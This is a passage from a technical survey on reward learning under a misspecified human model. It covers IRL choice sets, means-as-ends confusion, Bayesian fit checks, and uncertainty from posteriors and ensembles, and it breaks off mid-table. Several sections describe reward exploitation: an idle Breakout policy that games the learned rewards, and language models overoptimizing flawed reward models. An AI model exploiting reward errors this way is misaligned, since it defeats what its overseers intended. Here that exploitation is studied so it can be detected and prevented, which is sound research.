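Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, reach a more one-sided conclusion. Their example is someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. She wants the cup upright, but with her skills she can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that thinks she could have made any movement compares her attempt with many that spill less, and concludes that she wants to spill. To analyse such cases, they assume that the person always picks her best available option. They then prove the following:

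- A robot that overestimates her options rules out at least as many reward functions as one that knows her real options. With equal prior weights, this makes it at least as confident. In the worst case, it gives a wrong reward function a probability of 1 and the true one a probability of 0.
- A robot that underestimates her options rules out no more reward functions than it should. In the worst case, it thinks her demonstration was the only one she could give, so every reward function explains it and the posterior equals the prior.

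Waiting for the person to reveal her options doesn't solve the problem, because she is trying to show good movements. If she can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate a small choice set from the demonstrations by adding noisy copies, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less often. Most of these spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this method estimated the intended rewards more accurately than either a method that allowed every movement or one that added only noisy copies. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks impossible to demonstrate properly, which suits a method that treats each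 demonstration as the best the person can do. If a skilled user tilted the cup on purpose, the robot might correct her.

The two papers give opposite advice, since Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. This is partly because the proofs about coffee assume perfect choices. If a person never makes mistakes, an extra option can only rule out reward functions. With noisy choices, it can also make the learner less certain. Suppose a driver takes a ring road that scores 3 for both speed and quiet instead of the bypass, which scores 5 and 1. With β = 1, the learner assigns a 77% probability to her having a weight of 0.2 on speed rather than 0.8. If the learner's choice set wrongly includes a lakeside road scoring 1 for speed and 5 for quiet, both weights make her choice equally likely, and the probability falls to 50%.

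The effect therefore depends on which options the learner adds. When Jonnavittula and Losey simulated noisy people with specific handicaps, such as slow reactions or limited vision, overestimating their options still made the robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew choice sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's model also included, as an option she had rejected, a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot became less certain than it should have been and still performed badly, with a regret of 0.67. In both papers, the most serious errors come less from the size of the list than from including better options the person could not take and too few of the worse ones she avoided.

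### Plans that the data cut short

A learner can also misjudge how far ahead a person is looking. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) discuss this problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for cases where the learner has only short-term data on people's long-term plans. Suppose a navigation app records the first five minutes of each trip. Every morning, a driver chooses between a pleasant street and an unpleasant one that leads to the motorway. The unpleasant street gives her 2 points less reward, but the motorway later gains her 5, so she takes it on 95% of mornings. The app never records the motorway, so with β = 1 it infers that the unpleasant street is better by 3 when it is actually worse by 2, and each further morning makes the app more certain.

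Recording the whole plan helps, but small errors in the behavioural model then compound. Suppose a student studies on all 60 evenings before an exam. If the true explanation gives each evening's study a probability of 99%, the whole sequence has a probability of 55%. A learner whose model of planning is slightly off might instead put the probability for each evening at 95%, and so the probability of the whole sequence at only 5%. If a rival hypothesis, that she simply enjoys studying, gave each evening a probability of 99%, the evidence would then favour it by about 12 to one.

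Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm can follow when a system mistakes a step towards a goal for the goal itself. Their example has three states and can be told as a story about a ferry. A driver loves an island, but on an ordinary day she has only a 1% chance of getting a ferry ticket. When she gets one, she spends a day in the queue and a day on the island, then goes back to ordinary life. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day in the queue −1 and a day on the island 20. If she goes whenever she can, she averages 19 points every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. The worst plan is to join the queue and stay there, which averages −1 a day.

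Suppose a system plans her days using a reward function that gives the queue +1 because she always joined it willingly. Staying in the queue then yields a reward of 1 a day, while going to the island and starting again yields only about 0.21, so the system keeps her in the queue permanently.

In the paper's terms, the system has confused reward with value, which is the reward a person can expect from a state onwards if she acts well. The authors consider learned reward functions of the form

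learned reward = (1 − κ) × true reward + κ × value

where κ is the degree of confusion. (They also allow rescaling and adding a constant.) In the ferry example, a κ of just over 6% is enough to keep her in the queue. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed κ above zero, however small, the system will choose the worst possible plan if the final goal is valuable enough and the chance of setting out for it is low enough.

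Under the confused reward function, the driver gets a bonus for every day in the queue and never loses it. Rewarding progress towards a goal would be harmless if she lost the same bonus on leaving the queue.

Ordinary methods can produce this confusion because they usually assume that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip. But she may also consider where each clip ends, and prefer one that ends in the ferry queue because the island comes next. Marklund and colleagues study comparisons between single steps from the same starting point. If these comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward function equals the value function, apart from a constant. It predicts every comparison perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the mistake. In the ferry example, the system then chooses the queue whenever the island is worth more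 than about 1.01.

These theorems apply to one small world, and the authors think their formula for confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever people can only rarely reach the most rewarding states but can easily linger in unrewarding states that lead to them.

### Which mistakes preserve the ranking

Every behavioural model is wrong somewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives an exact condition for which errors a learner can tolerate. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the person's real way of choosing. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour under f. By one of the paper's standards, the learner succeeds if this function ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward function.

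They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if one can turn into the other through a combination of three changes: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, moving rewards between stages, and redistributing rewards among an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. If f would get the ranking right for someone who really behaved as it describes, then it also tolerates g exactly when

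g(R) = f(t(R))

for every reward function R, where t makes only changes of these kinds. In other words, the real person must behave just as the assumed model would if her rewards had changed in a way that preserves the ranking.

A wrong β meets this condition, because it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a constant. The learner that assumed β = 1 for a driver with β = 3 estimated her weight on speed as 0.2 instead of 0.4. This error arose only because the learner required the weights on speed and quiet to add up to one. If it had allowed weights of any size and seen choices between varied pairs of roads, it would have found 1.2 for speed and 1.8 for quiet, which are in the correct ratio. Whether a wrong β distorts the learned values therefore depends on the hypothesis space.

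The condition can fail when a driver has a false belief about the roads. Suppose a driver with a weight of 0.2 on speed wrongly believes that the back street is as noisy as the main road. She then prefers the main road by 0.4. A learner with β = 1 that assumes she knows the true noise levels will infer a weight of 0.6. It will recommend the main road, although she would prefer the back street if she knew how quiet it was.

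This test counts even a slight change in the ranking as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove differences that don't affect the ranking, including overall scale, and then calculate a distance from 0 to 1, which is 0 only when the two functions rank all policies alike. A behavioural model is ε-robust to another if the learned reward function is never more than ε from the true one. They find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors by this measure.

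How large the error appears depends on the measure. Suppose there are only two roads, and the driver prefers the back street by 0.02. With β = 1, she should take it on 50.5% of trips, but a slight habit of following the car in front reduces this to 49.5%. The learner infers that she prefers the main road by 0.02. The error is tiny in raw numbers, but the ranking has reversed. Because the distance ignores scale, it takes its maximum value of 1. The mistake barely harms this driver. It would matter more if the system relied on the ranking and her preference looked weak only because her β was low.

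### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the reward function's parameters θ, such as the driver's weights. Their learner picks the θ that makes the data most probable under its model of the person's behaviour. They measure the error in that model by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

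Their first result is pessimistic. It applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any limit on the KL divergence, they construct a person who stays within the limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error of the learner's parameter estimate is more than half the largest possible. This person differs from the model only in finding actions within tiny intervals around those in the dataset unusually attractive. The intervals are small enough to keep the KL divergence low, but they contain all the learner's data and so determine its estimate.

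This requires a remarkable coincidence between the person's quirks and the recorded data. Each recorded action is the most probable one for her in the technical sense, but she would rarely produce a dataset made up entirely of such actions. Hong and colleagues therefore also consider the average error over the datasets she would really produce. They prove that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

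if both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave. This means that when the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least an amount set by c. An action can't become less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again.

The bound is useful when the model is nearly right and choices are fairly noisy, as the route example shows. Suppose the driver's weight on speed is 0.4, the learner knows that it lies between 0 and 1, and the learner assumes β = 1. From unlimited choices between the main road and the back street, it reaches these estimates:

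| Driver's real β | Learner's estimate of the weight | Actual error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With β = 3, the bound allows an error of more than half the possible range. The bound is weaker here because a more reliable driver's choices become nearly certain at extreme weights, so the curve is almost flat there and c is small. The bound also applies to the squared error, so reducing the KL divergence a hundredfold lowers the bound on the error itself only tenfold.

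Hong and colleagues also calculate upper limits on the KL divergence for people who are short-sighted or who misjudge the effects of their actions. In both cases, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias, but the limits can be very loose. In one of the paper's test worlds, where people have five actions and value the distant future highly, the limit for misjudged effects is about 75,000 times the size of the misjudgement.

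The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grids, simulated people could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the learner had to infer. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, which made the dangerous goal more tempting, and others were short-sighted, which made the nearby waypoint more tempting. In a moon-landing game, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

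They then recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play made substantial errors about the pad's position, and the errors shrank as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human behaviour into its model. This is evidence that better models can help with real human mistakes. But the learner had to find only one number, and mixing in the imitated behaviour is an unusually direct way to improve a model. Correcting one bias while overlooking another may not reduce the errors as steadily.

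### What separates the pessimists from the optimists

The optimistic bound and the pessimistic analysis can both be correct because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguities that behaviour alone cannot resolve. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders, as with the driver with the preference of 0.02, and that functions far apart can rank policies identically.

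Hong and colleagues also criticize strong log-concavity as an obscure condition that the earlier paper leaves mostly unexamined. The condition can fail in simple cases, such as their grid of nine squares where moving up is the best action when a parameter is low or high, but not in between. Seeing the person move up therefore supports two separate ranges of the parameter. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity does not hold could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

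The bound also limits only the error in the parameters, not the harm from acting on them. Hong and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar environment can magnify even a small error, so performance can't be bounded without some knowledge of where the system will be used. The optimistic result is most relevant to a system with a well-understood task, parameters that the data can identify, and an environment much like the one it learned in.

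Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do bound performance, for a known set of environments. Their learner chooses in which of these environments an expert should demonstrate a task. The main analysis assumes that the expert follows the maximal causal entropy model with a known β, but an extension covers experts who are slightly mistaken. It assumes that there is some reward function close to the true one that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Once the learner has enough data, with high probability and up to constant factors,

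loss from using the learned rewards ≤ estimation error + the expert's own loss

More demonstrations shrink the estimation error, but they don't remove the expert's own loss, which is how far she falls short of the best possible performance in the environment where she does worst. The learned reward function therefore ends up roughly as good a guide as the expert herself.

The extension also covers an expert whose β differs from the assumed one, because she acts as if her rewards were larger or smaller. Her own loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β.

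However, the mistakes must be very small. The permitted distance between the two reward functions shrinks as β rises and as tasks get longer. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, a β of 20 and tasks of 100 steps, the reward weights may be off by only about five millionths, on a scale where their overall length is at most 1. Larger mistakes might also do little harm, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also requires the same nearby reward function to explain the expert's behavior everywhere. A driver who knows every street in one town but only the main road in the next would not meet this condition, because she would seem to prefer quiet in the first town and speed in the second.

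## How a learner can notice that none of its hypotheses fits

Bayes' rule compares a learner's hypotheses with one another. In the earlier example, the driver took the back street on 55 trips out of 100, and the learner favoured "loves quiet", which predicts the back street on 80% of trips, over "loves speed", which predicts it on 20%, by just over a million to one. Those odds measure relative fit, or how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Absolute fit is whether any hypothesis predicts the data adequately.

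Absolute fit is easy to check here. A driver who takes the back street 80% of the time will take it on about 80 trips out of 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The real driver took it on 55, more than six standard deviations below 80. "Loves speed" fits even worse, since it predicts 20 trips and 55 is almost nine standard deviations above that. The posterior doesn't show that both fit badly, because it depends only on the ratio between the hypotheses' predictions.

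### Comparing simulated data with real data

The posterior predictive check is a common test of absolute fit. It is based on the idea that an adequate model should make the observed data look plausible (*The Posterior Predictive Null*, 2021). The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, uses it to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then calculates some summary, T, of each dataset. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose T is at least as extreme as that of the real data.

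For the driver, T could be the number of trips on the back street. Only about one simulated dataset in a million has 55 or fewer such trips, and nearly all of those datasets come from the rare simulations that use "loves speed".

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checks on whether any hypothesis fits have to come from outside Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner acts as if one of its hypotheses were exactly true, while the scientist who wrote them down knows they are approximations. Even a learner whose prior gives the truth no weight will expect to converge on the truth.

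An obvious remedy is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if someone could calculate the probability of the data under this hypothesis, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. Suppose a driver takes the back street on 70 trips out of 100, and the learner gives "loves quiet" and "none of the above" equal prior weight. If "none of the above" means that she picks at random, the data favour "loves quiet" by about 220 to one. If it means that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the data favour "none of the above" by about two to one.

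Gelman and Shalizi illustrate their approach with a study of how income affected voting in each American state. In their first model, income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the model's predictions against survey responses, the two did not match, so they let the effect vary by state. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

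A useful test of a model looks for a specific error that would spoil a specific conclusion. The aim is not to prove the model false, since any model of social behaviour will fail some test if there is enough data. For example, a driver might choose a road each Monday and keep to it until Friday, taking one road on 60 of her 100 trips over 20 weeks. A learner that treats each trip as a separate decision can match that share by adjusting the weight she places on speed, so checking the share will reveal no error. But if the trips were separate decisions, she would switch roads 47 times, give or take 5, whereas she can switch at most 19 times if she chooses weekly. Counting switches therefore exposes the false assumption that made the learner's interval too narrow.

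The check on her overall share was bound to pass because the learner had used the same data to choose its hypothesis. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) notes that if a model is correct, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a posterior predictive p-value like the one used here is not, even with unlimited data. One solution is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, though this loses some information.

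### Whether the check can itself be Bayesian

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a posterior shows only which hypotheses are "less bad" than others, and that analysts must check whether the best one is any good, but he objects to using a p-value for that check. In his example, an analyst fits a straight line to 50 data points that follow a curve, with a few outliers. To measure the curvature, Kruschke compares the two end points with the two middle ones and gets a p-value of 0.116, too high for most analysts to reject the line. He then adds a curvature term to the model and estimates it with Bayes' rule. The estimate is 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the data clearly curve.

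Kruschke concludes that analysts should use checks to get ideas for a larger model and then fit that model. Otherwise, someone who wants to reject a model can keep trying summaries until one gives a small p-value. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) take a similar position in *The humble Bayesian*. They keep Bayesian inference as the central method but ask the analyst to judge whether its conclusions can support claims about the real world.

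This reply works well when somebody can see what is missing. An analyst who notices a curve can add a term for it, but a route learner that finds 55 trips where it predicted 80 has no way to come up with street lighting as the missing factor. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) raise this difficulty themselves in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*. They can imagine an AI system that fits and even expands models, but ask how it would judge a mismatch between predictions and data without a little person inside to look at the graphs. They also admit they have no rule for deciding when a mismatch is large enough to matter.

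### Using β as a warning light

Bobu and colleagues offer one way to automate part of that judgement. Learners usually fix β in advance. Their robot instead estimates β together with the reward function. If θ stands for the weights in the reward function, the robot keeps a probability for every pair of θ and β, and updates it after each human input:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β)

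If some θ captures what the person wants, her behaviour will look like a good attempt to get it, and the robot will infer a high β for that θ. If no θ does, her behaviour will look close to random under every θ, and the robot will infer a low β for all of them. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. The β values can only be compared if θ has a fixed scale, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore give all weight vectors the same length. In the route example, the weights add up to one, which serves the same purpose.

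The learner that became a million to one sure of "loves quiet" had assumed that β was about 1.16. Under that hypothesis, the back street is 1.2 points better than the main road, so the β that best explains 55 trips in 100 is

β = log(0.55/0.45) / 1.2 ≈ 0.17

The lower β is about 0.145 times the original value. With it, each trip down the back street multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, instead of 4. The back street is ahead by ten trips, so the odds are 1.22^10, or about seven to one.

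A full joint belief averages over many values of β. Bobu and colleagues used nine, from 0.01 to 100. If the route learner starts with equal weight on every combination of those nine values and its two hypotheses, the 100 trips give the following posterior:

| β | "Loves quiet" | "Loves speed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.03 | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
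| 1 or more | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Total | 68.8% | 31.2% |

The odds now favour "loves quiet" by only 2.2 to one, and the learner is almost certain that β is below 1. If the driver had instead taken the back street on 80 trips, the learner would have put more than 99.9% of its probability on "loves quiet" with a β of 1.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot raise a flag when the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. Here those values are 0.1 and 0.01, so the robot would raise the flag with a threshold of 0.5. It could then stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the input and carry on. Setting β = 0 is equivalent to ignoring the input, because the posterior then equals the prior. Ignoring the input prevents the robot from learning something false, but the robot may continue with the behaviour the person was trying to change.

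### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward functions covered only the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The researchers compared four situations:

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Result |
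|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β for "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations were unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

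The first two results are what the method should produce, and the other two show its weaknesses. In the third situation, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently gave the wrong explanation. Other paths went close to the laptop and gave a low β. When the robot combined all 12 paths, β stayed low, although the laptop explanation was slightly more probable than the others.

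In the fourth, the robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path. The path that scores best lowers the cup at once, then moves it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed natural to them but counted as a mistake under the robot's formula.

The researchers then turned to corrections, where the robot has to respond almost immediately and cannot update a full joint belief. They used a shortcut that compares the force of a person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

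β estimate = k / (2λ × (actual effort − smallest effort))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. If the robot can represent only the cup's distance from the table, a push straight down reduces that distance efficiently, so β is high. A mostly sideways push wastes effort by this measure, so β is low.

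Another 12 people each made single pushes to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot could represent what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these pushes to estimate how likely a given β was when the robot could represent the correction and when it could not. The robot could then learn from each push in proportion to the probability that it could represent the correction.

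Finally, they tested the whole system with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed the robot to correct the fault. Each fault appeared in one task where the robot's model included the relevant feature and in another where it did not. Every participant did all four tasks both with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept it fixed.

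When the robot's model lacked the feature, estimating β brought the final movement significantly closer to the desired one on the features the researchers measured (p = 0.001). The robot's weights also shifted less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two robots (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). Participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

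The last result makes sense, because a robot that can't represent the cup's angle won't learn to keep the cup upright, however well it estimates β. The method only stopped the robot from changing other things by mistake. It was also calibrated on earlier pushes that the researchers had labelled as explainable or not, and those pushes involved the same kinds of misfit as the test. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would detect other kinds.

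### What a low β can mean

A low β shows that the learner's model predicts a person's behaviour badly, but it doesn't show why. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a missing value from a wrong behavioural model. Ordinary carelessness also lowers β. At least three drivers could take the back street on 55 trips out of 100:

- One weighs speed and quiet equally and chooses with a β of 1.16.
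- One loves quiet but chooses carelessly, with a β of 0.17.
- One loves quiet but avoids the back street after dark because it is unlit. She takes it on 48 of 60 trips by day and 7 of 40 by night.

The learner cannot distinguish the three drivers by the total alone, but it can with other data. Gelman and Shalizi recommend looking for patterns in whatever a model treats as noise. If the learner splits the trips by time of day, it finds that the third driver's share falls from 80% to about 18% at night, while the other two show no such change.

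The learner can tell the first two drivers apart by how often each chooses the motorway over the high street. The motorway scores 2 higher whatever the weights, so this choice tests only how reliably a driver picks the better route. The balanced driver takes the motorway on 91% of trips and the careless one on only 58%. A driver who seems careless in every choice may really be careless, but if she seems careless only when speed and quiet conflict, the learner's model of how she trades them off is probably wrong.

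Another warning sign, which Milli and colleagues proposed, is a robot that disobeys a person's first orders.

### When a misfit leaves little or no trace

The opposite error, a high β when the model is wrong, can come from a flexible hypothesis space. Suppose a learner has 1,024 value models, each of which makes its own firm prediction about every choice. Suppose also that the person's choices have nothing to do with any of the models, and that each model is right about half the time by luck. After one choice, about 512 models fit perfectly. After ten, there is still a 63% chance that at least one does, in which case the learner would infer that the person is highly reliable and has slightly unusual tastes. After 20 choices, the chance falls to about 0.1%. With a million models, it would take about 30 choices to bring the chance that low.

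Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for expressive hypothesis spaces and conclude that the learner needs more data and more varied data. Variety matters because if a wrong model happens to explain a choice, observing that choice a hundred times will not reveal that the model is wrong.

If a missing consideration always varies with one in the model, as noise did with speed in the earlier example, the learner cannot detect it even with unlimited data of the same kind, and β will look normal. The demonstrations near the laptop are a real example of this problem, and they became informative only because some people happened to take a path that separated the two explanations.

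*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained on human preferences. It writes the learned reward as

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that the preference data reward but that doesn't make answers acceptable in use, and α measures how well the reward matches real acceptability. If α is 0.5, an answer with q = 0.4 and s = 1 scores 0.7 and beats one with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, which scores 0.55. While q and s rise together, the reward looks like a good predictor. The paper gives an example in which it does so during training, but using it to train a language model lowers the share of answers that are acceptable.

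### Checks on reward models

The same question of absolute fit applies to the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues cite a large body of work showing that the usual method recovers the true scores if people's choices follow the model. They ask instead which patterns of choice the model can represent. Fitting the model doesn't answer this, because the fit always produces scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes one way to fit it, by finding the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of people's choices. This works for any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true.

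A learner can therefore measure misfit by what the scores fail to explain. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the earlier example of circular preferences, where each majority was two-thirds, the log-odds add up to 3 × log 2, or about 2.08. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair, the standard error of this sum is about 0.37, so the data would clearly contradict the model.

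Researchers can try to change how people choose instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by teaching participants about a particular preference model and comparing their choices with those of a control group. It measured fit by how probable the model made the choices, and by how many the model predicted correctly with its random element removed. The results supported the hypothesis that teaching moves people's choices towards the model. This could make the data easier to interpret, but a better fit after teaching does not show that the model describes what people would otherwise have preferred.

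These checks can miss disagreement between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of people who made them. Suppose half of drivers rank three roads A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each road then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if everyone ranked the roads at random. The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly in both cases. Asking each driver to rank all three roads would reveal the difference, because B would always come second in the first case but only a third of the time in the other. According to the survey, identifying the types requires rankings of at least three options.

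Researchers can also test what a reward model has learned about particular qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six tasks that each test a different dimension of preference. The paper reports that reward models often do not capture several dimensions well at once, and that benchmark scores correlate strongly with how well language models trained with those reward models match human preferences. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that a single accuracy figure would hide, but only on dimensions that its designers thought to include.

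## Posteriors and ensembles: what their spread does and does not measure

A check of absolute fit works only if someone chooses a suitable test. Many systems rely instead on the spread among several reward functions that all seem plausible, either samples from a posterior or an ensemble of separately trained models. If these functions score an option very differently, the system treats it as risky. But the functions can agree closely and all be wrong.

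### Sampling reward functions for Atari games

The route learner can list its hypotheses and calculate a probability for each. When there are too many hypotheses to list, a learner can draw samples from the posterior by taking a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small random change to its current reward function. For both the old and new versions, it multiplies the prior by the probability that version assigns to the data. If the change raises this product, the learner always accepts it. If the change lowers the product, the learner accepts it with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. After many steps, the reward functions along the walk are approximately a sample from the posterior.

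Sampling reward functions from a posterior used to be too slow for video games. To find the probability of a demonstration under a proposed reward function, the learner had to work out how to play well under that function, which took more than ten hours for a single sample. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, introduced a faster method called Bayesian reward extrapolation. It learns from comparisons between recorded games, so the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on each recording's total reward under the proposed function. For each of five Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of mediocre play by their real scores and trained a neural network to summarize each screen as 65 numbers, or features. They then froze the network and sampled only the weights on those features, which gave them 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

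To evaluate a policy, they ran it 30 times, averaged the features it produced, and applied each sampled reward function to those averages. This gave 100,000 estimates of the policy's return, or total reward. They reported the mean and the 5th percentile, which 95% of the estimates exceed. If the posterior is reliable, the true return has a 95% chance of exceeding that percentile.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Policies A to D in the table come from successive stages of training on the real score. Two more policies trained on learned rewards. Brown and Niekum noticed that the learned rewards tended to favour long games, so they added a policy that never releases the ball. It scores no points, but its game continues until the software times out.

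| Breakout policy | Mean return over the posterior | 5th percentile | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the average sampled reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Does nothing | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 |

The policy that does nothing has the highest mean and the lowest 5th percentile. Most of its high mean comes from small rewards that add up over almost 100,000 steps. The 5th percentile exposed the problem only because at least 5% of the sampled reward functions gave idling a clearly negative return. If 96% of them had instead given each idle step a reward of 0.001, the 5th percentile would have been about 100, the highest in the table.

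The posterior also ranked the other six Breakout policies correctly, and it was nearly right for Space Invaders. It did worse in the remaining three games, as these pairs of policies show:

| Game | Policy | Mean return over the posterior | 5th percentile | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2,618.5 |
| Beam Rider | Trained on the average sampled reward | 97.4 | 61.2 | 878.7 |
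| Seaquest | B | 43.9 | 19.8 | 813.3 |
| Seaquest | Trained on the most probable reward | 56.8 | 24.1 | 570.7 |
| Enduro | A | −12.0 | −163.0 | 7.7 |
| Enduro | Trained on the most probable reward | 208.6 | −176.5 | 569.7 |

In each pair, the worse policy has the higher 5th percentile, so a cautious reading of the posterior would not have helped. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, the worse policy also has the higher mean. Brown and Niekum suspect that the 65 features fitted the rankings of the recordings too closely. Every sample used the same features, so an error in the features could not show up in the spread of the samples.

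### Training several reward models

Researchers mostly use ensembles to measure uncertainty in reward models for language models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for doing so. They train several reward models, often on the same data with different random seeds, and treat disagreement between the scores as uncertainty. The scores first need a common zero point, because two models that differ only by a constant make the same Bradley-Terry predictions but could appear to disagree. One way to achieve this is to penalize a model during training if its scores for a pair of answers don't add up to about zero.

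In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. They replaced human judges with a reward model with 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its judgements and combined the smaller models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

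In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. Its choices scored up to about 30% higher than those of a single small model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training judgements, the advantage rose to about 75%. With this noise, choosing by the average eventually made the answers worse, but the two more cautious rules avoided this. When the researchers instead trained the language model on the ensemble's scores, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

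Coste and colleagues point out that taking the lowest score in the ensemble prevents this kind of exploitation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Their experiment could not show how often this condition holds for human values, because it used another language model's score as the true reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 outputs, two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time.

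They then built ensembles of five. On a task of summarizing online posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ones from before the selection:

| What chose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
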